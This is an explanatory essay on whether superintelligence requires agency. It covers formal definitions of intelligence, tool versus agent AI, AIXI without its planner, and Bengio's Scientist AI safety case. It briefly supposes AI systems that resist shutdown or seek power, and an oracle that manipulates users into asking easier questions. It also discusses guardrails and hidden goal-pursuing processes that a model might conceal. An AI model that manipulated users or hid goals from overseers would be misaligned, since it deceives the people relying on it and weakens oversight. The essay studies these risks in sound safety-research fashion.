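# Does High Intelligence Require Agency, and Is Agency the More Efficient Route to It?

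## What the question is, and what intelligence and agency mean

The question is whether a superintelligence has to be an agent and, if not, whether building an agent is still the more efficient way to get one. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of them, at nearly all cognitive work. An agent is a system that selects actions because of their expected effect on some goal. People and other animals have both intelligence and agency: they understand their surroundings, want things and act to get them. AI researchers and philosophers disagree about whether the two must also go together in machines. Much of the interest comes from safety research, since a system that resists shutdown or seeks power does so to achieve a goal.

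Two AI systems could help find a drug in different ways. The first answers chemists' questions. They give it the published literature and their own measurements, and ask which protein to target, which molecules are likely to bind to it, how toxic each is likely to be, and which experiment would be most informative. The system returns probabilities and explanations, and the chemists decide what to make, test and abandon. The second system runs the project. It is told to find a drug, and it orders compounds, schedules laboratory robots, reads the results, drops lines of work that fail, and continues for months until a molecule passes the tests. Both approaches might lead to the same molecule.

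Someone who says that intelligence needs agency could mean three different things about this pair:

- **Necessity.** The question-answering system cannot exist at the required level, because producing answers that good already takes a system that pursues goals.
- **Tendency.** Such a system can exist, but capable systems tend to turn into agents, either because training produces goal pursuit that nobody asked for or because users connect the answers to machinery that carries them out.
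- **Efficiency.** Agents reach a given level of capability with less data or less computation. The writer Gwern Branwen's case for agents is largely of this kind.

These claims need different evidence. A single question-answering system with a superhuman command of medicine would refute the necessity claim but not the other two. An experiment in which an agent learns faster than a non-agent supports the efficiency claim, but doesn't show whether the non-agent would eventually have reached the same level. In practice, though, if the route without agency takes a thousand times more computation, a developer with a finite budget may as well treat agency as necessary.

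### Two ways to define intelligence

The best-known formal definition of intelligence builds goals in from the start. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments. They then turned the phrase into a score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

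Here $\pi$ is the system under test, represented as a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and its own actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. Each $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward for $\pi$ in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. The score $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the weighted sum of the expected rewards over all environments in $E$.

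The weighting favors agents that do well across many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns a lot of reward in chess and almost none elsewhere, so it scores below a crude learner that picks up simple regularities everywhere. AIXI has the highest score. It is a theoretical system that considers every computable environment it might be in and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can compute $K$, so nobody can build AIXI, and the score is a definition that can't be used directly as a test.

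Two of Legg and Hutter's small examples show how much agency a high score requires. In one, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the player wins them by guessing the number of heads. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. The guess doesn't affect the coins, so a system that only predicts can play perfectly by reporting the most likely outcome. In the other, the player stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting gives a small reward. Climbing gives none, but sliding down on the next turn gives a reward sixteen times as large as resting on that turn would have. A system could predict the result of every move without error and still do badly if nothing made it choose the move with the better result.

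To score well over all environments, a system must produce outputs that lead to reward later. Under this definition every highly intelligent system is an agent, so the necessity claim follows from the meaning of the word "intelligence". The wording is typical of the field. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) lists five definitions of general intelligence, all of which mention goals or reward.

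Legg and Hutter allow that something might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective at all, but they set this case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That reasoning applies to a system with no outputs, but not to the question-answering drug system, whose forecasts chemists can check against experiments. The formalism can treat answering as an action and accuracy as its reward, but the reward then belongs to the test rather than to the system. The symbol $\pi$ stands for any rule that turns histories into outputs, including a fixed table of responses, so the word "agent" in this framework does not imply that the system chooses anything for its effects.

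A rival definition treats intelligence as skill at predicting and explaining. One version scores a system by how far it can compress text. A system that gives high probability to the words that actually come next can store the text in few bits, so good compression and good prediction are mathematically the same ability. Legg and Hutter reported in 2007, before today's language models, that the best compressors needed about 1.5 bits per character of English and that people, drawing on general knowledge, needed about 1. They also related the two definitions through Solomonoff induction, the ideal method for a passive environment, which produces a sequence regardless of what the system does. Solomonoff induction weighs every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity, and AIXI extends this method to environments that respond to actions. They preferred the active version because, they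 argued, success in the real world takes more than being an "insightful spectator".

The same complaint appears in two recent papers. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) collects five established definitions of intelligence and argues that prediction alone satisfies none of them. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions and finds the predictive one strong on most counts, but objects that if intelligence is prediction, then weather and earthquake forecasting systems are intelligent, and two people who both foresee rain are equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella. Chen therefore also requires the ability to benefit from one's predictions, which brings the agent back into the definition.

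Neither objection is decisive. A weather model forecasts only the weather, so a requirement of breadth excludes it, just as Legg and Hutter's weighting excludes Deep Blue. In the umbrella example, most people would probably say the two walkers are equally intelligent and differ in how much they mind getting wet, which fits the predictive definition. That definition also leaves open whether high intelligence requires agency, since a system could know more pharmacology than any human team, and explain it better, while leaving every decision to the chemists.

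### What makes a system an agent

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of AI, for assuming that any advanced AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument, which distinguishes agents from tools. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing set of data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool tells its user what A is, what intermediate results it would probably have and which other actions also score well. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores many routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick the driver into taking it.

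Tool AI in this sense computes and displays information or plans and leaves all action to people. The term overlaps with "oracle" and "predictor". An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky complained that writers of the time mostly pictured the oracle as an agent locked in a box, with its own aims and therefore a motive to mislead. A predictor is a system trained to give accurate probabilities for data, with no preference about what happens, so it can serve as an oracle without that motive.

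Critics of the distinction focus on the first step, which both instruction sets share. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, had already responded to a similar proposal by arguing that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, since it must plan which knowledge to acquire and choose its answer from an enormous space of possible responses. If so, "calculate which action" involves some agency, and deleting "execute A" does not remove it. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software already runs powerful searches in tool mode. Route-finding software shows that search and execution can be separated, but it searches a fixed map with a known scoring rule. It remains uncertain whether a search through all of pharmacology could run without goals of its own.

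Karnofsky's test depends only on what happens to the plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) breaks agency into three components. Affordances are the actions available to a system, which determine how much it can change the world. Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. An entity is agentic if it has all three. A person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move, may be very intelligent and have strong wishes, but has no affordances. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Agency therefore requires intelligence, but nothing in these definitions rules out intelligence without agency. The paper relies on this possibility in proposing Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals.

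All three components come in degrees. Bengio and colleagues argue that a classifier that only learns to give accurate probabilities is not goal-directed, but one that artificially puts double weight on one category has a very small preference. Other papers use finer scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can change their environment), the complexity of the goals they can pursue and the generality of their abilities. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities, including representing the environment, planning and learning from the gap between expectation and result. A motion-sensitive light switch ranks very low on these scales. By their account, AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, is not usually an agent, because it takes no action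 beyond making predictions. AlphaFold also shows that a pure predictor can handle one part of the drug problem very well, but it covers one narrow domain and so provides little evidence about general intelligence.

Because agency comes in degrees, proving that high intelligence requires some agency doesn't prove that it requires a lot. An argument might prove, for example, that a superintelligence must choose which calculation to perform next. That is a weak form of goal pursuit, and proving it necessary would not show that a superintelligence must also form plans for the outside world and defend them against interference over several months.

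### Where the system ends

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system has agency also depends on the reference frame used to measure it. A frame includes a choice of the system's boundary, a way to tell whether the system is the source of its own actions, a standard for which goals are meaningful, and a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. For example, the boundary around a person holding a stick can include or exclude the stick. Depending on the standard for goals, one can credit a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, with the goal of setting rooms to 20 degrees, or a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. They add that the relation between intelligence and agency is not yet well understood and may depend on the choice of frame.

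Once we choose a frame, we can test the answer within it, so the choice does not make the answer arbitrary. The 2018 paper *Agents and Devices* compares two explanations of a system's behaviour, the best-fitting goal and the best-fitting mechanical rule. It expresses agency as the probability that the goal is the better explanation, relative to the observer's assumptions.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts another test, under which a system is an agent if it would change its behaviour on learning that its actions affected the world differently. The project-running system passes because it would order elsewhere if told that a supplier never delivers. A predictor asked how strongly a molecule binds to a protein fails, since it gives the same answer whether the chemists will act on it or throw it away.

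Whether an AI system built on a language model counts as an agent can depend on where its boundary is drawn. The model alone is a function from text to probabilities for the next piece of text. Bengio and colleagues hold that such a model, trained only to match the distribution of human writing, is not goal-directed. A wider boundary includes the scaffold, which is software that gives the model memory, tools and a loop in which to act. The scaffold can write a goal into the model's input, carry out the action the model returns, add the result to the input and query the model again. The same model is then the core of a system that can order compounds and read results. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) holds that models may cross the threshold of agency when they gain the means to interact with external systems, and that each implementation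 should be judged separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that the profile of one underlying model may vary greatly with its tools and surroundings.

The widest boundary includes the user. A chemist and a question-answering system together pursue a goal, choose actions and learn from the results, so the pair is an agent even if the software is not. A system that acts only through people can still have a large effect on the world. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 0-to-5 scale of efficacy, such a system rates 4 if its influence is comprehensive, the same as a system with intermediate influence that handles physical objects directly.

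Calderonio interprets human involvement differently. He imagines a fully automated car factory that redesigns the car to work around a missing part but does nothing until a person presses the start button, and he concludes that such machines execute a program and do not act. The argument bears on who is responsible for the car, but it is weaker as an account of agency, because a system that someone else switched on can still select each later step for its effect on a goal.

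If the user counts as part of the system, the claim that high intelligence requires agency becomes trivial, since every useful intelligence serves somebody's goals. The disputed question is whether the automated part, either the model alone or the model with its scaffold, must pursue goals to reach a superhuman level.

### How these systems learn, and what efficiency means

Arguments on both sides often refer to two training methods. The first, pretraining, trains a model to predict a large fixed body of data, such as text, one word at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the actual next word would have received a higher probability. The penalty is larger when the model gave the actual word a lower probability. It is one bit for a probability of one half and three bits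 for one eighth. The text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so the model cannot lower its penalty by changing what comes next.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, receives a score called a reward, and learns to score higher. A drug-design system trained this way might propose a molecule, have a robot measure how well it binds, and receive the measurement as its reward. Nobody tells the system which molecule would have been best, so it has to try alternatives, and its choices determine what data it sees. Developers often combine the two methods. Bengio and colleagues observe that language models typically become goal-directed in the later stage, when developers train them to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly.

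Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a system needs to reach a given level of performance, and compute efficiency is how little calculation it needs. A system that learns to judge toxicity from 1,000 laboratory tests is more sample-efficient than one that needs 10,000, but the second is more compute-efficient if it uses a tenth of the calculation. Developers can often trade one for the other. For example, the rules of Go fit on about a page of code, so a program can play against itself to generate as many practice games as its computers allow, which takes more calculation but fewer human examples.

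Definitions of intelligence treat experience and computation differently. Legg and Hutter's score is higher for systems that learn quickly from experience, but it doesn't account for how much they compute. They defend this omission by arguing that if a rat had human-level abilities, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. François Chollet's definition, one of the five in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, is that intelligence is the efficiency with which a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. By that definition, evidence that agents learn from less data would be evidence that they are more intelligent, so the claim that agency is more efficient would no longer be only about resources.

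Chai and Railton give the basic reason to expect such an advantage. They argue that acting on an expectation is always also an experiment, because the result can contradict the expectation, and so agency is "a core element" of how AI systems can become more intelligent. Their main example is AlphaZero, which reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it improved as they removed human input. In a board game, though, an experiment takes a fraction of a second of computing, and the rules give an exact result. A drug experiment can take weeks, and a drug-research system that extracts more from existing records may need fewer new trials than one that learns mainly by acting.

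## Whether a system without goals could be superintelligent

One way to test the claim that high intelligence requires agency is to take AIXI, the most capable agent anyone has defined, remove the part that pursues goals, and look at what is left. This part is easy to remove because the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed AIXI as a combination of a predictor and a planner.

### AIXI without its planner

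The predictor is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It assigns a probability to every string of data $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

$U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The sum covers every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of that program in bits. $M(x)$ is therefore the chance that the computer prints $x$ when its program comes from random coin tosses, so data that a short program can produce gets a high probability. To predict the next bit $b$, one divides:

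$$M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

Observing $x$ eliminates every program that would have printed something else. The forecast is a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions, with most of the weight on short programs.

Solomonoff proved that this method learns any computable pattern. Suppose a computable rule $\mu$, which may include randomness, generates a sequence of bits. Then the expected sum of the squared gaps between the forecast and the true probability, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most about $\tfrac{\ln 2}{2} K(\mu)$, where $K(\mu)$ is again the length of the rule's shortest description. For a rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this bound is about 347. On average, the forecast is therefore off by more than ten percentage points at most about 35,000 times, however long the sequence runs.

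AIXI applies the same method to a world that responds to actions. At step $t$ it takes the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[r_t + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\,a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each $e$ is what AIXI receives at one step, an observation together with a reward $r$, and $m$ is the last step it plans for. The final sum, on the right, is Solomonoff induction again. It adds up the programs $q$ that would respond to those actions with those observations and rewards. Everything to its left is the planner. The bracket totals the future reward, the sums over $e$ average over what might happen, and each "max" picks the best action at that step given what has happened by then.

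Deleting the planner leaves a function that takes a history and a proposed action and returns probabilities for what would follow. These are the same probabilities that AIXI used, so the function predicts exactly as well as before on any given history, but it doesn't rank outcomes. Suppose the history contains years of laboratory records, and the predictor gives molecule A a 70% chance of binding to the target protein and molecule B a 40% chance. A planner rewarded for binding makes A. Flipping the sign of the rewards in the bracket leads the planner to make B instead. The predicted probabilities stay the same, because only the bracket specified which outcomes were better.

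A system could in principle predict as well as any system can, by Solomonoff's standard, and have no goals. High intelligence therefore does not require goals in principle, unless we define intelligence as the achievement of goals.

The argument does not show that anyone could build such a system. $M$ adds up infinitely many programs, and no computer can work out which of them would ever print $x$. AIXI has the same problem, so this doesn't favour agents. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for linear gains in intelligence. They also describe a more practical way to build the predictor. Training a large model to predict a huge and varied body of data can count as a rough, feasible version of Solomonoff induction, one that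 improves with scale. In their account, AIXI's design would then add planning to the predictor, and they cite work suggesting that the predictor could in principle handle most of the hard part of AIXI's task.

Removing AIXI's planner leaves a predictor that has to rely on data other people collect, a disadvantage that isn't apparent from the formula. AIXI runs experiments without being told to, because reducing its uncertainty about how its world works raises the reward it can expect later. The predictor does as well as AIXI at predicting from the same history, but AIXI may end up with a more informative history.

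The other disadvantage of a predictor is that it evaluates plans but does not search for them. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a trillion plans of twelve steps. AIXI's formula searches all of them because it ignores limits on computation, but a chemist with a perfect predictor would still have to think of the right plan to ask about. The chemist could use the predictor for part of the search by asking what the successful molecule is likely to look like, given that there is one. How much of the search can be done this way is a practical question, and the formulas don't determine the answer.

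### Whether intelligence is the ability to steer

A critic might accept all this but deny that the predictor is intelligent, because they define intelligence as the ability to steer the future. Yudkowsky proposed a measure of this ability in 2008. A system's score is the number of times the set of possible outcomes must be halved to get down to the fraction that are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it brought about. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits. The stripped-down AIXI has no preferences to rank outcomes by, so it gets no score.

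If that settles the matter, it does so through the choice of a word, as Legg and Hutter's definition does. Whatever the drug chemists called the system, it would still give them better answers than any human could.

A more interesting version of the objection is that giving correct answers is already a kind of steering. A test with 100 yes-or-no questions has $2^{100}$ possible answer sheets. A system that gets every question right has hit a 100-bit target, and it didn't do so by luck, so something must have aimed it. For a trained predictor, the training process did this by adjusting the model until its outputs matched a fixed set of facts. But the target is a set of answers, and hitting it doesn't require ranking the ways the world could go. If the system predicts toxicity, the facts about chemistry determine which answers are correct, and its estimates don't become more accurate if chemists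 make one molecule and abandon another.

### Whether intelligence needs a living body

Johannes Jaeger, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, bases the connection between intelligence and agency on biology. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he lists seven minimal characteristics of general intelligence: reasoning, problem solving, learning, common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity, and creating new ways to represent what one knows. He argues that only the first three can be formalized, and that AI research is limited to them.

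Jaeger's explanation of goal-setting starts from autopoiesis, or self-manufacture. A living cell makes its own proteins and membranes, and these maintain the conditions it needs to make more of them. Its first goal, to go on existing, comes from this organisation, and nobody gave it that goal. By this standard a bacterium that swims towards food is an agent, although it doesn't think. An algorithm always has a task that somebody else supplied. Even a language model trained on nearly everything was given the task of completing text. Jaeger concludes that algorithms cannot be agents, that there is no true general intelligence without agency, and that artificial superintelligence is a myth.

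Some of Jaeger's argument supports the view that a system without goals could be superintelligent. He accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular cognitive tasks, and he insists that they have no goals of their own. If algorithms came to outdo people at nearly all cognitive work, they would be superintelligent in the ordinary sense and, by his account, would still have no agency.

Jaeger's case against a superintelligent system without goals rests on four characteristics that he thinks algorithms can't have. A drug-research system doesn't need to set its own goals, since the chemists already have one. It does need common sense, new concepts and a way to handle ambiguity, but the evidence on these now counts against him. Jaeger wrote that a purely syntactic system contains no double meanings, yet current language models explain puns and point out when an instruction has two readings.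 Even if this is mimicry, as he could reply, it would be just as useful to a chemist who needs to know what an ambiguous laboratory note means. AI systems can also do a lot with the characteristics that can be formalised. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

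Jaeger's account also concerns where a goal comes from. A program that gets its goal from outside lacks what Jaeger calls natural agency, but, as with Calderonio's start button, the outside origin doesn't stop the program from being an agent in the sense that matters for the drug project and for safety.

### Whether new concepts need interaction with the world

The hardest objection to dismiss comes from Alexander Lerchner, another co-author of the DeepMind report. Physical quantities such as the voltage in a chip vary continuously, and Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that a voltage counts as a 0 or a 1 only because someone has decided which ranges stand for which symbol. It argues that only an agent with experiences can make that decision, and that symbol manipulation therefore cannot produce consciousness.

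Genewein and colleagues extend the idea to superintelligence. Their "abstraction barrier" hypothesis is that a system trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot go beyond them. They imagine training a modern model on just as much text, but with its content limited to the science known before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. To get past the barrier, a system might have to form concepts from raw sensor data and refine them by interacting with the physical world.

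This hypothesis combines two ideas, that new concepts require experience and that they require interaction, and the case for the first is weak. Lerchner does not claim that only living things can be conscious. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which examines his argument, emphasises that its primary target is machine consciousness, and separates this from theories that explain biological thinking as computation by physical mechanisms. Getting from "this system has no experiences" to "this system cannot find a useful new concept" would take a further premise. As a small counterexample, Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, built a simple artificial learner that forms abstract concepts, by a definition that they could check, and uses them to apply old knowledge to new situations. Inferring an unobserved variable is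 much less than inventing the concept of force, but few people would credit so simple a program with experiences.

Ried and colleagues' learner was an agent, however, so it doesn't count against the idea that concepts require interaction. Astronomy provides partial evidence against that idea. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses largely from Tycho Brahe's measurements, though no one could intervene on a planet to see what it would do. Passive data were enough because they were precise and Kepler was willing to try unfamiliar shapes. Solomonoff induction doesn't need interaction to reach new concepts either. It considers every computable hypothesis, including those no human has thought of, and gives a law of gravitation more weight as soon as that law provides a shorter account of the observations.

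Passive data can still be insufficient. If two theories predict the same records and differ only about what would happen under a new intervention, thought alone cannot decide between them. Someone has to intervene, but that could be a chemist who runs the experiment and gives the system the raw readings. Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions, organisms and weather take time to unfold, which would limit how fast any AI could confirm new concepts. An agent in charge of the laboratory would face the same reaction times. It might waste less time between experiments or choose better ones, but that would only make it more efficient. If the abstraction barrier is real, it mainly limits training on human text, and it would stop an agent trained on that text just as it would stop a predictor.

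### Google DeepMind's answer

Genewein and colleagues address this question under the heading "Does AGI have to be 'agentic'?", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system about as intelligent as a typical person. They answer that high-level cognitive ability can theoretically be separated from agency, and that an oracle could answer questions at a superintelligent level without goals of its own. This is a notable concession, because they define superintelligence as reliably outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. Their approach to measuring intelligence is also inspired by the score of Legg and Hutter, both co-authors of the paper, which rewards only successful action.

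They expect agents to matter more in practice. Human supervision is slow and expensive, so there is economic pressure to remove it, and they think the systems with the greatest impact will probably be fully autonomous. They reject the necessity claim but accept a form of the tendency claim.

They add, however, that an oracle that interacts with a lasting world is already an agent, one whose actions are pieces of text and whose control over the world is limited. Even if its only goal were to minimise its future prediction errors, it would have an incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate its users into asking easier questions, such as getting the chemists to ask when the sun will rise instead of which molecules will bind.

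Whether a system without goals could be superintelligent depends largely on what "goal" means. AIXI's predictor with a screen attached would count as an agent in the broad sense used in Legg and Hutter's formalism, even though it has no preferences. A system has an incentive to manipulate only if it selects its answers for their effect on its later errors. Training on a fixed set of old records does not give it that goal. Whether it might acquire such a goal anyway is a separate question, and the most developed proposal for a goal-free system is largely an attempt to prevent this.

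### Scientist AI

That proposal is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues set out in 2025. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The inference machine does not pick the best theory and reason from it. It averages over all of them, in proportion to how well the data support each one:

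$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{data}) = \sum_{\text{theories}} P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{theory})$$

This is the standard Bayesian rule for prediction, and Solomonoff induction is the special case in which the theories are all possible programs.

The design handles uncertainty by averaging the predictions of competing theories, weighted by how probable each theory is. Suppose three theories of liver toxicity fit the laboratory's records, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and they put the chance that a new molecule is toxic at 2%, 10% and 90%. A system that used only the leading theory would report 2%. The weighted average is 13.2%, and most of that comes from the least likely theory. The chemists learn that the molecule is riskier than the leading theory suggests, and they can see which theory to test next. A 2025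 paper co-written by Pietro Greiner of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, develops this idea into a mathematical bound on the chance that an AI's action will break a safety rule when several theories of the world remain plausible. The paper leaves open how to turn the bound into a working safeguard.

Training towards accurate probabilities also explains why Bengio and colleagues regard an ordinary classifier as free of goals, while one that gives extra weight to a category is not. Take a classifier that sorts molecules into toxic and safe, and a group of similar molecules of which a fraction $p$ are toxic. If the classifier reports the probability $q$, its average penalty in training is

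$$-\,w\,p \log q \;-\; (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

where $w$ is the weight on toxic cases. With $w = 1$, the penalty is lowest at $q = p$. If 20% of the molecules are toxic, the best report is 20%, and the data leave no room for anything else. With $w = 2$, the lowest penalty is at $q = 2p/(1+p)$, which turns 20% into 33%. If someone swaps the two labels, the first classifier's reports swap with them and nothing else changes. The second still leans towards whichever category carries the extra weight. Nothing in the data explains that lean, so it acts as a small preference for one output over another when the evidence is the same.

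The chemists may have a good reason to treat a missed toxic molecule as twice as bad as a false alarm. They can apply that judgement themselves if the model reports its 20% estimate without adjusting it for the cost of errors. In this design the model supplies only probabilities, and the people who use them make the value judgements.

Bengio and colleagues add two safeguards. The training objective stays fixed and does not depend on the system's interactions with the real world. Users can also ask for predictions about a hypothetical world in which the Scientist AI does not exist or has no influence, so that publishing a forecast cannot make it come true. Bengio and colleagues also argue that more computation makes the design safer, because it brings the model closer to the training objective's single best solution, the correct Bayesian probability. They propose to derive good experiments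 from the system's probabilities, without training an agent to choose them.

They intend the system to help human scientists, to check the actions that AI agents propose, and eventually to help build superintelligence more safely. In the first role, it is the question-answering drug system described at the start, with a specification of how it would work.

### From a research plan to a safety case

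LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio to develop AI systems that are safe by design, announced its launch on 3 June 2025 (LawZero, 2025). Its main publication on Scientist AI so far is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical safety case presented in July 2026. The paper replaces the world model and inference machine with a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, and an Explainer, which suggests helpful intermediate statements. If the question is whether a conjecture follows from some axioms, the Explainer might sketch a proof. The Predictor then judges the steps and averages over several such suggestions to reach its answer.

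The most important change in the 2026 design is that it labels almost every source as a record that someone made a claim. An ordinary language model learns what people would write next, and people make mistakes, flatter, and argue for what they want. The 2026 design instead records a company's statement that its compound is harmless as "the company stated, on this date, that the compound is harmless". Whether the compound is harmless is a separate, unobserved variable, which the Predictor has to estimate from the rest of the data. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations go in as facts.

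This matters for capability as well as safety. A perfect imitator of pharmacologists would repeat their shared errors, whereas a system that estimates the truth behind their claims could, if it works, become more accurate than any of them. *AI Safety* (2026) also argues that the labels let the Predictor evaluate people's goals without adopting them.

Training must also be what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it may reward or select a version of the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, and even saving several versions and keeping the one that performs best after release. Events that follow from a prediction can enter a later dataset as ordinary observations, but they do not affect the current training run.

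Anything that requires action goes into the scaffold, which is code that people can inspect. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm, and blocks those above a set threshold. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the surrounding system compares the predicted consequences with its safety limits before it permits the installation.

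The central theorem concerns whether training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its use, even behind the guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified serious harm above a chosen limit. At any point in training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues define the two quantities by grouping Predictors according to how far they are from the correct probabilities. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any such group before training, when the Predictors are still random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. They argue that both numbers are small because serious harm would take many errors that all support the same harmful plan. Such patterns are rare among all the ways of being wrong, and training does not push Predictors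 towards them.

They illustrate the scale with a mental health chatbot. To harm 100 users through 100 critical exchanges each, the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 exchanges in the dangerous direction. If each error had a 1 in 100 chance and the errors were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

A trained model's errors are rarely independent, though. A Predictor that had learned one bad rule, such as treating a warm tone as a sign of safety, could misjudge all 10,000 exchanges at once. Bengio and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but without it the reassuring number no longer follows, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ could be much larger. They also acknowledge that the bound weakens if harmful errors lie along directions in which the model can change a lot without a worse training score. Given the assumptions, the proof takes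 a few lines of algebra, so the case depends on whether the two quantities are small, and neither can be calculated directly. Researchers can search for dangerous Predictors among models with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim, but a search that finds none would not establish it.

### What LawZero has built, and the open objections

As of November 2026, LawZero's published results on Scientist AI were mainly theoretical. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's summary of the safety case, describes experiments as proposals. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?*, dated 10 November, said researchers were still building the system. None of these publications gives a trained Scientist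 AI's score on any test of knowledge or reasoning, so there is no measurement yet of how it compares with a language model.

The cost of building the Predictor is also unknown. Bengio and colleagues specify that it should not start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. LawZero would therefore have to pay to repeat much of the training that other developers have already done. It would also have to separate claims from facts across an enormous body of text, and the safety case gives requirements for that step but no finished algorithm.

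Critics can also ask whether the labels will work outside science. In politics or anecdotal medicine, nearly all the data are claims, and the Predictor would rarely see an established fact to learn from. Bengio and colleagues reply that whenever a source asserts something, the Explainer must include the truth of the assertion among the possible explanations, so the Predictor gets practice at estimating truth in every field. They expect true statements to be favored because one fact can explain many people's claims, as a coin being round explains many independent reports that it is round. The reply is less convincing where many people share a mistake, since a common misconception also explains many claims. Bengio and colleagues class their expectation as an assumption that needs testing.

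Exact Bayesian averaging is also impossible for any realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues accept this and say that their accuracy results hold in the limit of ample data and computation. Short of that limit, the system should widen its margins or decline to answer. This is a reasonable safety policy, but a system that often declined to answer the hardest questions would not be superintelligent, and the theory gives no estimate of how much computation would make such refusals rare.

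Another problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. A model might contain information, or even a goal-pursuing process, that never shows in its answers. The design makes such things harder to hide, because the Explainer must put its reasons into sentences and the Predictor's probabilities for those sentences must be consistent with one another. Bengio and colleagues concede that the design doesn't solve the problem, since some internal representations may have no equivalent in words. For those cases, they rely on the theorem's conclusion that dangerous patterns of error are rare.

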